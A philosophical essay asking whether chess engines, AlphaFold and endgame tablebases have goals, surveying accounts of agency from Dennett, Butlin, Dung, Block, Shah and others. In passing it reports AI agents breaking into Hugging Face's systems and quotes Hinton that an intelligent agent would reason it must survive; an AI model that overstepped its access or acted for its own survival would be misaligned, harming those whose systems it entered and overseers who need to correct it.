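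Fortnow knows that simple instructions can have results nobody can foresee. Rice's theorem, a basic result in computer science, implies that no general method can tell from a program's code whether its output will have some interesting property. But he warns against treating our failure to understand a program as evidence that it has desires. If an AI seems to pursue a goal, he says, that is a property of its training and not a sign of independent agency. The argument comes to this:

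1. A computer program only follows instructions.
2. Anything that only follows instructions wants nothing.
3. So Stockfish and AlphaFold want nothing, however well they perform.

The same argument can be tested on a brain. A neuron fires when signals from other neurons push its voltage past a threshold. It has no more choice about this than a processor has about adding two numbers. No single neuron wants anything, yet a person can want lunch. Two readers raised this problem in the comments. One asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation and, if so, by what mechanism. The other suggested that instruction-following at a low level might be agency when described at a higher level.

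Fortnow could answer that brains do not compute, but the post offers no argument for that. He could accept that people want nothing either, in which case the engine is no different from its programmers in this respect. Or he could say that the whole person wants things and the neurons don't, but then premise 2 is false, because a whole can want something even if each of its parts only follows rules. The argument needs another difference between engines and brains. One candidate is that people wrote Stockfish's search instructions, whereas nobody wrote the laws that neurons obey. However, that is a difference in where the systems come from, not in whether they follow instructions.

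His warning about complexity still holds despite this objection. People may well be too quick to see desires in a system they do not understand. But that mistake does not explain why people attribute a goal to Stockfish, because anyone can read its search code and see that it picks the move with the highest score. In this case, knowing the mechanism is a reason to attribute a goal, at least in the behavioural sense.

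### Programmed goals and evolved goals

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry (2026) argues that people use the word "goal" for two very different things, and he traces the difference to a system's origins. On his account, evolved creatures have drives that stay the same across situations, that they cannot bargain away, and that come with a sense of self and a deep impulse to stay alive. The "goals" of digital systems are narrow, context-dependent targets that involve no self. He writes that if nobody asks such a system anything, it will just sit there until the end of time.

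Boudry does not think a goal has to be conscious. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings has no idea that it is deceiving anyone, but he argues that the deception still serves an interest, because the genes that produce the markings become more or less common in later generations depending on how well it works. He calls this a locus of interest, meaning a unit whose own future copies are at stake in the outcome. A language model that "deceives" a user has nothing comparable at stake once people are using it. Boudry quotes the technology theorist Eric Drexler, who observes that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive.

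Stockfish is hard to place under this distinction. Its volunteers judge changes by test games, so a piece of its code spreads to later versions or disappears depending on the results, which somewhat resembles selection among genes. Boudry would presumably answer that this is domestication. He compares developers to dog breeders, who for thousands of years chose the animals they liked without understanding genetics, and he notes that today's AI systems, unlike dogs, have no wild ancestors. People decide what counts as success for Stockfish, and after they release a version, nothing that happens in a user's game affects whether anyone copies it.

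Having future copies at stake is also a poor test for goals. A mule is almost always sterile, so finding food doesn't help it pass on its genes. It still gets hungry and looks for food because natural selection shaped its ancestors. If past selection is enough to give a mule goals, we need a reason why past training could not give AlphaZero any. Boudry could reply that natural selection rewarded survival, while AlphaZero's training rewarded only winning at chess. That is a good reason to doubt that AlphaZero has a drive to stay alive, but not to doubt that it has the goal of winning.

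Some of Boudry's readers objected that a system needs no consciousness, malice or ego to act against people's interests. One cited the agents built on OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and argued that a system only has to be very good at optimising along a given path to do this. Those agents could write code and use a network, so the case has little bearing on Stockfish or AlphaFold. Boudry accepts that natural selection could produce machines with drives of their own if they copied themselves in the wild for millions of rounds, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

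### What counts as an agent

Many philosophers would say that the argument so far has skipped a step by asking which goal an engine has before asking whether it can have goals at all. Tyler Burge, a philosopher of mind, gave an influential account of the simplest kind of agency, which he called primitive agency. Pollon (2019) examines this account in detail in *Agency in the Natural World*.

Burge thought philosophers demanded too much when they required agents to have beliefs and intentions, and he was willing to count even single-celled creatures such as paramecia as agents. In his account, an action is "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that comes from its central capacities and not just from one of its subsystems. A paramecium acts when it eats, because it turns its whole body so that its gullet faces the food. Proteins passing through its membrane don't count as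 its action, because that process involves only part of the organism. Similarly, when a person turns their head towards a noise, the turn is their own behaviour, but the tiny jumps their eyes make during it belong only to their visual system.

Burge's account relies on the term "central capacities". Animals with brains have an obvious centre, but a paramecium does not, and Pollon argues that Burge never explains what the term means for such a creature. Without an explanation, no biological finding could count against the account, and Pollon concludes that it is trivial. The missing explanation also makes the account hard to apply to a chess engine. Stockfish's search coordinates a move generator and an evaluation function, and all three together produce the move, so by analogy one could call the move the behaviour of the whole program. But Burge was writing about organisms, and his account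 excludes Stockfish only in the sense that he did not set out to cover it.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent. The definition is meant to apply beyond living things.

The first condition for agency is individuality, which means that the system itself must set the boundary between it and its surroundings. A living cell does this by continually making its own parts, including the membrane that encloses them. A desk, lamp and computer form a "workplace" only because people find it useful to group them together. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's identity cannot depend on an observer, since the observer would also be an agent and would need another observer to identify it, and so on without end. The name "Stockfish" could refer to the code, to one running process, or to all the copies running on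 people's computers, and nothing in the program determines which of these is playing the game.

Next comes what they call interactional asymmetry. The agent must be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. They express the idea in three equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q$$

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each changes in response to both under a set of conditions *Q*, so neither has a special role. The third equation breaks this symmetry because the agent changes one of the conditions, *p*, over some period *T*. The paper's example is a person diving from a cliff. Gravity does nearly all the work during the fall, as it would for someone who slipped, but the diver started the fall with a few leg movements. A chess engine cannot change the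 rules or the clock, but it can trade queens, which alters what both sides can do for the rest of the game. It is debatable whether that changes the conditions or only the environment.

The remaining condition, normativity, requires the activity to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the agent. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they are not her actions, because they serve no aim of hers. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. If it fails to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings, it will fall apart, so its own make-up, not a designer, determines what counts as failure.

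Engines do badly on this test. DeepMind chose the scale that gives a win +1, and the program does not change when it wins or loses a game after training. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms from outside, such as social ones, if the individual takes them on and success or failure has some effect on it. A loss during training does affect AlphaZero, because it changes the weights. But it does not put the program at risk of falling apart, and DeepMind's scale stays the same whatever the weights become.

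Barandiaran and Di Paolo have both kept to this approach. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still grounds agency in systems that maintain themselves far from equilibrium and would run down if their activity stopped. Di Paolo told a journalist for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) what an artificial agent would need. He imagined a robot whose skills weaken when it does not use them and which overheats when it does. Such a robot could not be indifferent to what it did, and it might ask to put off a task until tomorrow. For Di Paolo, its most basic concern would be staying in existence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the same journalist that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals would work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

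Di Paolo may be right about what it takes for a machine to care. But the definition makes self-maintenance part of what "agent" means, and that requirement may not help someone who wants to know what a system will do. A chess engine whose goals all come from DeepMind will beat an opponent just as badly as one with goals of its own. The fact that a goal came from outside also doesn't show that it isn't the system's. People get their taste for sugar from evolution and much of their ambition from their parents, and we still consider both their own.

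### Goals that come from learning

The philosopher Patrick Butlin takes the worry about borrowed goals seriously. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he agrees that an agent's behaviour must be subject to a standard, but argues that the right kind of learning can create one. He begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an agent must learn to respond selectively to something in its environment, as a bird learns to eat red pellets. Butlin objects that this theory counts too many things as agents. The image classifier AlexNet, for example, learns to respond to pictures of pandas with the label "panda", but it does not pursue anything.

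AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and its actions affect the situations it meets next. To do well, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later.

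He explains it with Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning. The system keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate by some fraction of this error:

$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a factor that can reduce the weight of later rewards. Suppose a program sacrifices its queen and delivers mate on its next move. Only mate earns a reward, which is 1, and γ is also 1. All estimates start at zero, and each correction is half the error. After the first game, the estimate for the mating move is 0.5 and the estimate for the sacrifice is still zero. The estimate for the sacrifice rises to 0.25 after the second game and 0.5 after the third. The program comes to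 choose the sacrifice because it leads to mate, although giving up a queen has never earned any reward directly.

Butlin counts a system as an agent if its outputs come from learning of this kind. He thinks such learning also answers the question about standards. Natural selection gives a heart the function of pumping blood because it preserved hearts that pumped. But a heart is only part of an organism, and it has a function but no goal. Reinforcement learning preserves whatever makes the whole system earn more reward over a series of actions, so the whole system acquires a goal.

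AlphaZero fits this account well. It does not use Q-learning, but it learns from the results of games, and the positions it meets depend on the moves it has played. Butlin holds that a system stays an agent after engineers freeze its weights, because its outputs still come from the same learning history. On this view, AlphaZero is an agent in use as well as in training, and it becomes one gradually as learning replaces random play. Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model of their environment may reasonably be said to act for reasons. AlphaZero also searches ahead, but it uses rules its programmers supplied.

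Stockfish, by contrast, does not seem to meet Butlin's standard for agency, despite its extraordinary look-ahead. Butlin says that planning with a model supplied by a programmer is not enough, because it involves no learning. Stockfish's evaluation network did learn, but by supervised learning from positions that Leela had already scored. Butlin considers a similar case, in which engineers use supervised learning to copy the behaviour of a reinforcement learner. He holds that the copy is not an agent, even if it behaves exactly like the original, because its own training was never sensitive to consequences. The volunteers' test games complicate this verdict, because they select code for its effect on winning whole games, and Butlin allows that the right kind of selection can give rise to goals. But this selection takes place among people and versions of the program and is not learning by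 the engine.

The case is easier to make for AlphaFold than for chess engines. AlphaFold was trained to match known protein structures, and its prediction for one protein does not affect which protein it receives next. It feeds its output back into itself several times, but training pushes that output toward the known structure and does not reward it for what it makes possible later.

The drawback of this account is that two identical programs can differ in whether they are agents. Butlin accepts this, and also holds that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. This may be acceptable if we are asking whose goals they are, but it is much less attractive if we are trying to predict behaviour, since the two programs will play the same moves.

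### Agency by degrees

The philosopher Leonard Dung doubts that it is useful to give a simple yes or no to whether a system is an agent. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes five dimensions on which a system can have more or less agency.

A system must be goal-directed to be an agent at all. The minimal form of goal-directedness requires only that attributing a goal to the system helps people predict, understand or control it. A chess engine and a bacterium both meet this standard, but a pocket calculator does not, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out. A more demanding form requires the system to represent how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and to use this to choose its actions. Stockfish seems to meet even this standard, since it scores future positions and works out which moves reach them.

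Stockfish does less well on the other dimensions. Autonomy begins with the ability to start acting without a request, and Stockfish does nothing until someone tells it to search. Efficacy is the power to affect the world without a person in between, and Dung rates it as low for programs that act only in virtual environments. Planning, in the sense Dung takes from Butlin, requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, so Stockfish may get no credit for its hand-written search. The last dimension, intentionality, requires beliefs and probably also the ability to reflect on one's reasons, and no chess engine comes close to meeting that standard. Dung thinks the forward search that Butlin calls acting for reasons is just the demanding form of goal-directedness.

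The account is informative because it can describe a system as strong in one respect and weak in another. But its two main commitments are in tension, because Dung wants an account of agency to be somewhat neutral about a system's origin, yet he refuses to count planning that a programmer wired in. His minimal standard is also very easy to meet. He says a large language model trained only to predict text has the goal of predicting it accurately, because that description best predicts its behaviour. By the same reasoning, someone might say AlphaFold has the goal of predicting structures accurately. Dung's treatment of the calculator suggests he would disagree, since "it aims to be accurate" adds little to a description of what AlphaFold computes, but the same objection seems to apply to the language model.

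The table below compares these requirements. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves judge the bacterium against their conditions, and Dung says that chess engines and bacteria are minimally goal-directed. The other entries are inferred from the definitions and how the systems work, and several could be disputed.

| Requirement | Stockfish | AlphaZero in training | AlphaZero in use | AlphaFold | Bacterium |
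|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated behaviour of a whole organism (Burge) | No | No | No | No | Probably |
| Makes and maintains its own boundary (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Changes the conditions of its interaction (Barandiaran and colleagues) | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Norms of its own (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | In small part: a loss changes the weights | No | No | Yes |
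| Outputs shaped by learning (Butlin) | Partly: learned evaluation, hand-written search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear: mostly evolved |
| Learning sensitive to later consequences (Butlin) | No | Yes | Yes, through its history | No | Unclear: selection might count |
| Minimal goal-directedness (Dung) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Minimal planning, if learned (Dung) | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | No | No |

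None of these requirements depends on how well a system performs. The bacterium can do very little, but it satisfies the biological conditions better than any of the programs do. AlphaFold meets only one requirement in the table, which an image classifier also meets. Stockfish and Leela have nearly equal engine ratings, yet Leela, which learned from self-play as AlphaZero did, counts as an agent on Butlin's account and Stockfish probably does not.

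## The case that a goal is a way of describing a system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that whether a chess program has a goal depends partly on who is trying to predict it, whereas people who argue about Stockfish usually assume that the answer lies inside the program. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he called something an intentional system if people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. His main example was a chess computer as its opponent sees it.

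### Three ways to predict an engine's move

Dennett described three strategies for prediction, which he called stances. In the physical stance, we predict from the object's physical state and the laws of nature. Someone could in principle predict a chess computer's move by tracing the currents through it, but we mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when we predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing.

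In the design stance, we predict what something will do from how it is designed, assuming that each part will do its job. We can tell that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin without opening the typewriter. Similarly, someone with Stockfish's source code could follow its instructions with pencil and paper. But DeepMind reported in 2017 that Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second without sleeping would need more than two years to reproduce one second of that search.

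In the intentional stance, we ask what the system's goal is, what information it has and what the rules allow. Then we work out the most rational move and predict that the system will play it. If an engine can safely take an undefended queen, we expect it to do so. Dennett wrote that the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that a player's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent opponent.

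Predictions of this kind assume that the machine works as designed and that the design is good. Someone who knew the solution to Plaskett's puzzle would have expected Stockfish 14 to play the winning knight check, but would have been wrong when the engine searched to depth 30. The method also works less well when the predictor plays worse than the engine. A club player often can't guess Stockfish's next move, but can predict with great confidence that it will win.

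Running a second copy of an engine with the same settings is now an easier way to predict its moves. This is a design-stance prediction carried out by a computer, and under controlled conditions it gives the exact move. However, a copy of Stockfish predicts Leela's moves less reliably, while "it will take the free queen" works for Stockfish, Leela and Magnus Carlsen alike.

Dennett thought it was a mistake to keep asking whether the computer *really* has beliefs and desires, because we make the same calculation and the same prediction whether we call them beliefs, "belief-analogues" or stored information. He did not claim that a chess computer is conscious or has a mind like ours, and he called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because it only plays chess.

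He also thought that such explanations were incomplete. Saying that an engine "sees" a threat assumes the ability that needs explaining, which he called taking out a loan of intelligence. To complete the explanation, researchers must find a mechanism that does the job without understanding anything. They can do this in full for Stockfish's search, since the code generates the opponent's replies and compares their scores. Lance Fortnow's point that a computer only follows instructions therefore does not contradict Dennett, who expected some mechanism of that sort to underlie every successful description in terms of goals.

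### Why a useful description can also be true

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a test for whether a pattern is real, which answers the possible objection that the goal is only a convenient fiction. He printed several pictures of 900 black or white dots each, most of them showing five black bars under varying amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes fewer bits if there are few exceptions. In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that this saves nothing. For Dennett, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

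To apply this test to an engine's games, suppose the engine has 30 legal moves on each of 40 turns. Identifying each move from the full list takes log<sub>2</sub> 30, or about 4.9 bits, so the game takes 196 bits. Dennett remarks that in chess the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves. If it always leaves three candidates and the engine plays one of them, each move takes 1.6 bits and the game takes 63. The description also has to include a way to find the candidates. If a chess program of 4,000 bytes could do that, the bits saved would equal its length after about 240 games. Stockfish has played far more games than that, so "it plays to win" would pass the test easily, even with some extra bits for moves outside the three candidates.

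Dennett also uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Mathematicians have shown that a suitable arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. The arrangement would need about ten trillion cells. Because nothing in the grid is hidden, anyone could predict its future perfectly by applying the rule repeatedly. But an observer who realised that the pattern was playing chess could work out a good move and predict which cells would light up to represent it, with far less effort. The prediction could fail if the chess program is bad or if stray patterns drift in and break the machine. Even so, someone who knew only the rule for cells would miss a real regularity.

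Predictive success separates talk of goals from astrology, which also offers an elaborate system of patterns. Dennett notes that nobody has become rich by betting on astrology's predictions. Someone who bet on Stockfish to beat grandmasters, by contrast, would do very well.

The test gives us less reason to describe AlphaFold as having a goal. We can say that it aims at accurate structures but, as with the typewriter bell, we would make the same predictions from the design stance, by assuming that the program works as designed.

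### A table that plays perfectly

An endgame tablebase shows how little this notion of a goal requires. It is a stored table covering every position with few pieces, and complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings. The programs that build them start from every possible checkmate and work backwards, finding the positions that can reach a mate in one move, then the positions where every legal move leads to one of those, and so on. Most tablebases store the result of each position and some measure of the distance to it, so a playing program looks up the position after each legal move and picks the best. For simplicity, suppose the table stores the best move itself. The program then finds the right row and prints the move. It plays every position in the table perfectly without search, an evaluation function or learning.

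From an opponent's point of view, the table is an ideal intentional system. The prediction that it will never throw away a win is always right, which isn't true of Stockfish. The table also passes Dennett's test for a real pattern. With a king and rook against a king, there are at most 64<sup>3</sup> = 262,144 ways to place the three pieces. White never has more than 22 moves, so each move can be recorded in five bits, and the table of White's moves takes about 1.3 million bits. A program of a few thousand bytes could regenerate the whole table from the rules of chess, the instruction to mate as fast as possible and some way of breaking ties. The goal therefore allows a far shorter description than the table, although no row of the table contains it.

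The philosopher Ned Block thought a device like this showed a flaw in judging minds by behaviour. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always makes sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

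Block's argument can be set out like this:

1. The machine has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.
2. The way it produces its responses shows that it has no intelligence.
3. So a capacity for sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on the processing that produces the behaviour.

Block supported the second premise with a chess story. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He appears to be a genius until we learn his method. Block was willing to call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He claimed only that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence, and he admitted that he couldn't say much about the "richness" that his machine lacked.

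Such tables already exist for small chess endings, so anyone who objects that the conversation machine would be impossibly large must still decide what to say about them. Jones is a less exact match because he borrows his moves from grandmasters, while a tablebase gets its skill from a computation that ended before the game began. Nobody ever thought of most of the moves in a tablebase. Chess authorities long believed that a knight could generally hold out against two bishops, until a tablebase showed that the bishops usually win.

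Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant thought or reason, so Dennett can accept Block's verdict without giving up the claim about goals. Dennett had already written that the success of an intentional prediction does not confirm or disconfirm any particular picture of a system's design. Learning that the system contains only a table therefore does not refute the prediction. *Real Patterns* adds that it can be rational to use the simplest description of a pattern even when we have good evidence about which process produced it. On this reply, the tablebase plays to win without having a mind.

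The reply is consistent, but it makes "having a goal" mean rather little. Someone who asks whether an engine wants to win probably hopes to learn more than that its moves are good. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami suggests a different answer to Block. He argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, accounts for its lack of intelligence. Similarly, we can tell the tablebase from Stockfish by watching them play, provided that we look beyond the positions where they agree. With eight pieces on the board, the tablebase has no entry for the position and plays nothing, while Stockfish plays on.

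### What the system would do in new circumstances

In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum in 2021, a writer using the name jbkjr defended Dennett's view. jbkjr advised researchers to stop debating whether AI systems will "be agents" and to ask instead how much sense it makes to treat a given system as one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with most of this but thought it left a gap. Arguments about the danger of AI depend on behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

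Shah objects that these arguments rely on the prediction that an AI will do something new once people deploy it, and that this could lead to human extinction. If "agent" means only that we can reliably predict a system by ascribing goals to it, our evidence comes from situations we have observed, none of which involved extinction. We still need a reason to expect the predictions to hold in a situation that does. Shah thought that anyone who accepted Dennett's view of agency might have to conclude that AI risk "wasn't actually about agency". The reason would then have to come from something else, such as the details of how a system works, trends in the behaviour of past systems, or the kinds of solution that training tends to favour.

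By Shah's own criterion, a system is goal-directed if, for some goal, we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. The goal can't be something like "play the moves in this table", because that kind of description fits any system. Shah does not claim to have a general rule for excluding such cases.

In positions with seven or fewer pieces, the tablebase and Stockfish can both look as though they are trying to win. The criterion separates them once there are more pieces. Almost every middlegame position Stockfish meets is new, yet we can still correctly predict that it will find a strong move. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, the tablebase would keep mating its opponents and losing. Stockfish would too at first, but a programmer could change how its search scores a mate and have it trying to get checkmated the same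 day, though its evaluation network would still be tuned for ordinary chess. The tablebase would have to be recomputed from scratch. So "new circumstances" can mean new positions or new rules, and a system may meet the criterion for one but not the other.

Dennett would hardly object to a test of this kind, because he used one himself against the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose for food, and someone moves the bar an inch further away. If training had only linked a stimulus to certain movements, the mouse would take four steps and jab at empty air. Dennett expected it to take a fifth step. The example shows that he meant intentional predictions to extend beyond the training conditions, but it doesn't explain what justifies making them about an unfamiliar machine.

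jbkjr answered Shah that we can simply demand more of an intentional description and require it to hold in new conditions. To find a description that does, we would have to make assumptions about what causes the system's behaviour, such as how it is built and what its training favours. These assumptions would supplement the intentional stance, which would still define what we mean by an agent. Shah replied that he agreed with all of it. The exchange also gives Block's concern with inner workings a practical use. Knowing that a program is a table tells us what will happen when an eighth piece appears, and no number of perfectly played endings could have told us that.

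### What the observer has to choose

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame, meaning a set of decisions about what to count. Their four conditions for agency, drawn largely from the definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, are having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal or norm, and adapting one's behaviour to pursue it. They claim that judging each condition requires the observer to make a choice that facts about the system don't determine.

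The boundary of a chess engine is easy to move. Leela could be just the policy network, which rates the moves in one position at a time, or the network and the search together, which form a superhuman player that explores a tree of future positions. If Leela is just the network, the search that keeps calling it is part of its surroundings. Similarly, users who connect a tablebase to Stockfish can count it as part of the engine or as an external reference.

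For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on earlier work in which researchers look for agents in a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which. The result depends on the variables included. If the diagram contains only the position, the engine's calculation and the move, the move seems to originate in the engine. If we add the user who starts the search and the programmers who chose the scoring, the engine looks more like an intermediate step in a process that starts with them. Some diagrams are still more useful than others. One that leaves out the engine's calculation would not help explain why the engine played a particular move.

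Goals present a more serious problem, because any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat, stuck at one setting, can be said to have the goal of choosing that setting. A reward of zero for everything also fits every system, since it makes every action equally good. An engine's games fit the goals "win", "play exactly the moves that this version of Stockfish plays" and "do anything at all". We need a further principle to prefer the first, such as favouring short descriptions that rule out many behaviours. Dennett's appeal to usefulness is another such principle, and Abel and colleagues treat it as a possible way to choose between frames.

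Whether an engine adapts depends on which changes in behaviour we count. Leela's policy network and the tablebase both adapt if giving different moves in different positions is enough. Neither adapts if we count only changes made through learning, because Leela's weights are fixed, so the same input always gives the same probabilities, and the tablebase is fixed too. AlphaZero would still count as adapting during training.

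These examples are good evidence that people can describe one system in several reasonable ways, but they don't prove Abel and colleagues' claim that the choices are arbitrary. Abel and colleagues give no exact definition of a reference frame and no formal proof, and they say that both remain to be done.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by criticising attempts to measure goal-directedness, including recent numerical measures based on behaviour. One objection is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse heading for cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. Similarly, we could ask whether Stockfish wants to win or to win quickly. This is fairly easy to answer, since Stockfish scores a shorter forced mate above a longer one and plays accordingly. But we could not check every possible refinement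 of "win", and once only the two kings are left, no move could reveal any of them.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a system, because very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. Stockfish, Leela and a tablebase can all win the same rook ending, but a detector built for the internals of one may not work on the others. To test the approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and this classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, but allow that their choice of classifier may explain the result. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because the small networks only sorted data points into two groups and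 so had no goal in any demanding sense. Raw weights are also hard to interpret.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows how well a modelling framework fits a system and does not reveal an objective property of the system. They accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions, but they would prefer to observe how systems behave over time in realistic simulations.

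### Whether this leaves the question empty

A question can have right and wrong answers even when they depend on a frame of reference. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and 50 is wrong in both frames. Similarly, once we have agreed that "Stockfish" means the whole program and that a goal must predict its moves in unfamiliar positions, the claim "it plays to win" could have turned out false. By the same test, "it plays to lose" is clearly false. The analogy makes agency look better defined than it is, since physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames and nobody has such rules for agency.

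Whether Stockfish is an agent becomes an empty question when the person asking won't say what would count as one. Two people can give opposite answers because one uses "agent" to mean a system that searches among possible moves and the other to mean a living thing that keeps itself going, and no further fact about Stockfish would settle their dispute.

Dennett went further than this for people. He thought that two observers could ascribe different beliefs and desires to the same woman, disagree about some of her most important decisions, and do equally well over the long run, with no deeper fact to show which was right. Observers could disagree about an engine in a similar way. Suppose one says that Stockfish wants to win and another says that it wants positions with high scores. They will nearly always make the same predictions. They may disagree about a fortress, a position in which the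 weaker side has a defence that cannot be broken, although the evaluation function still gives the stronger side a large advantage. The first observer expects Stockfish to avoid the fortress if another line offers real winning chances, and the second expects it to head for the higher score. But anyone can read Stockfish's code and see that the search compares scores, so the second observer will be right whenever the search stops too early to show that the fortress holds.

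## What formal definitions of goal-directedness say about an engine and a predictor

Every behaviour maximises some utility function, so a definition that required nothing more would count every system as goal-directed. The proof takes two lines. Suppose that a system does π(*h*) after any history *h*, and score each complete history as follows:

$$U=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in the history is the one that } \pi \text{ picks}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

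The system always gets 1 and nothing can get more than 1, so it maximises *U*.

Any behaviour maximises some utility function. Others had noticed this before Rohin Shah, but in 2018 he used it to argue against the idea that a very capable AI must pursue goals because it will maximise expected utility. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his point with a creature that only twitches on the ground, which maximises a utility function that gives 1 if it does whatever it in fact does. Likewise, a chess program that resigns on its first move maximises a utility function that rewards resigning on the first move.

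The trick works because *U* refers to the system's own actions. If utility can depend only on the result of the game, the program that resigns gets the lowest possible utility, and saying that Stockfish does well becomes informative. But someone has to decide that only results matter, and Abel and colleagues would call that decision part of the observer's frame. A useful formal definition needs a principled way to rule out functions like *U*.

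### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a contest between two kinds of explanation. A device hypothesis describes a system as a mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent hypothesis names a utility function and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for it. The observer starts with even odds, watches the inputs *x* and outputs *y*, and applies Bayes' rule:

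$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

Here *M<sub>g</sub>* is the probability that the agent hypotheses, weighted by their initial plausibility, gave to the outputs that occurred. *M<sub>d</sub>* is the same for the device hypotheses. In the most general version, a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to write down gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. With this weighting, the agent hypothesis has no advantage in explaining the twitching creature, because a utility function that lists every twitch is about as long as a plain list of the twitches.

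The experiments used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, while under the agent hypotheses it heads for a balloon. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each set of hypotheses assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

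| The triangle's path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changes balloon halfway, if agents must keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Changes balloon halfway, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

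For the straight path the gap is 6.85, and *e*<sup>6.85</sup> is about 940, so the observer should give odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The observer should also attribute the slow path to an agent, because the triangle was unlikely to reach the balloon by accident. When the triangle switches balloons, the result depends on whether the observer has allowed for agents that change goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer's assumptions and call the resulting probability subjective.

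They did not test a chess engine, but they comment on the policy network of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high level even without tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. By the same reasoning, Leela's policy network and Stockfish are agents. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the setting".

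Assuming that an engine wants to win predicts its moves only for someone who can work out which moves win. In the grid experiments, the observer's program calculated the best route to every balloon beforehand. Nobody can do that for chess, except in endgames that tablebases cover. Orseau and colleagues also point out that if device hypotheses are penalized for computing time but agent hypotheses are not penalized for planning, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest doubling the length that counts against agents' utility functions to compensate, which may be sensible, but nobody has measured its effect.

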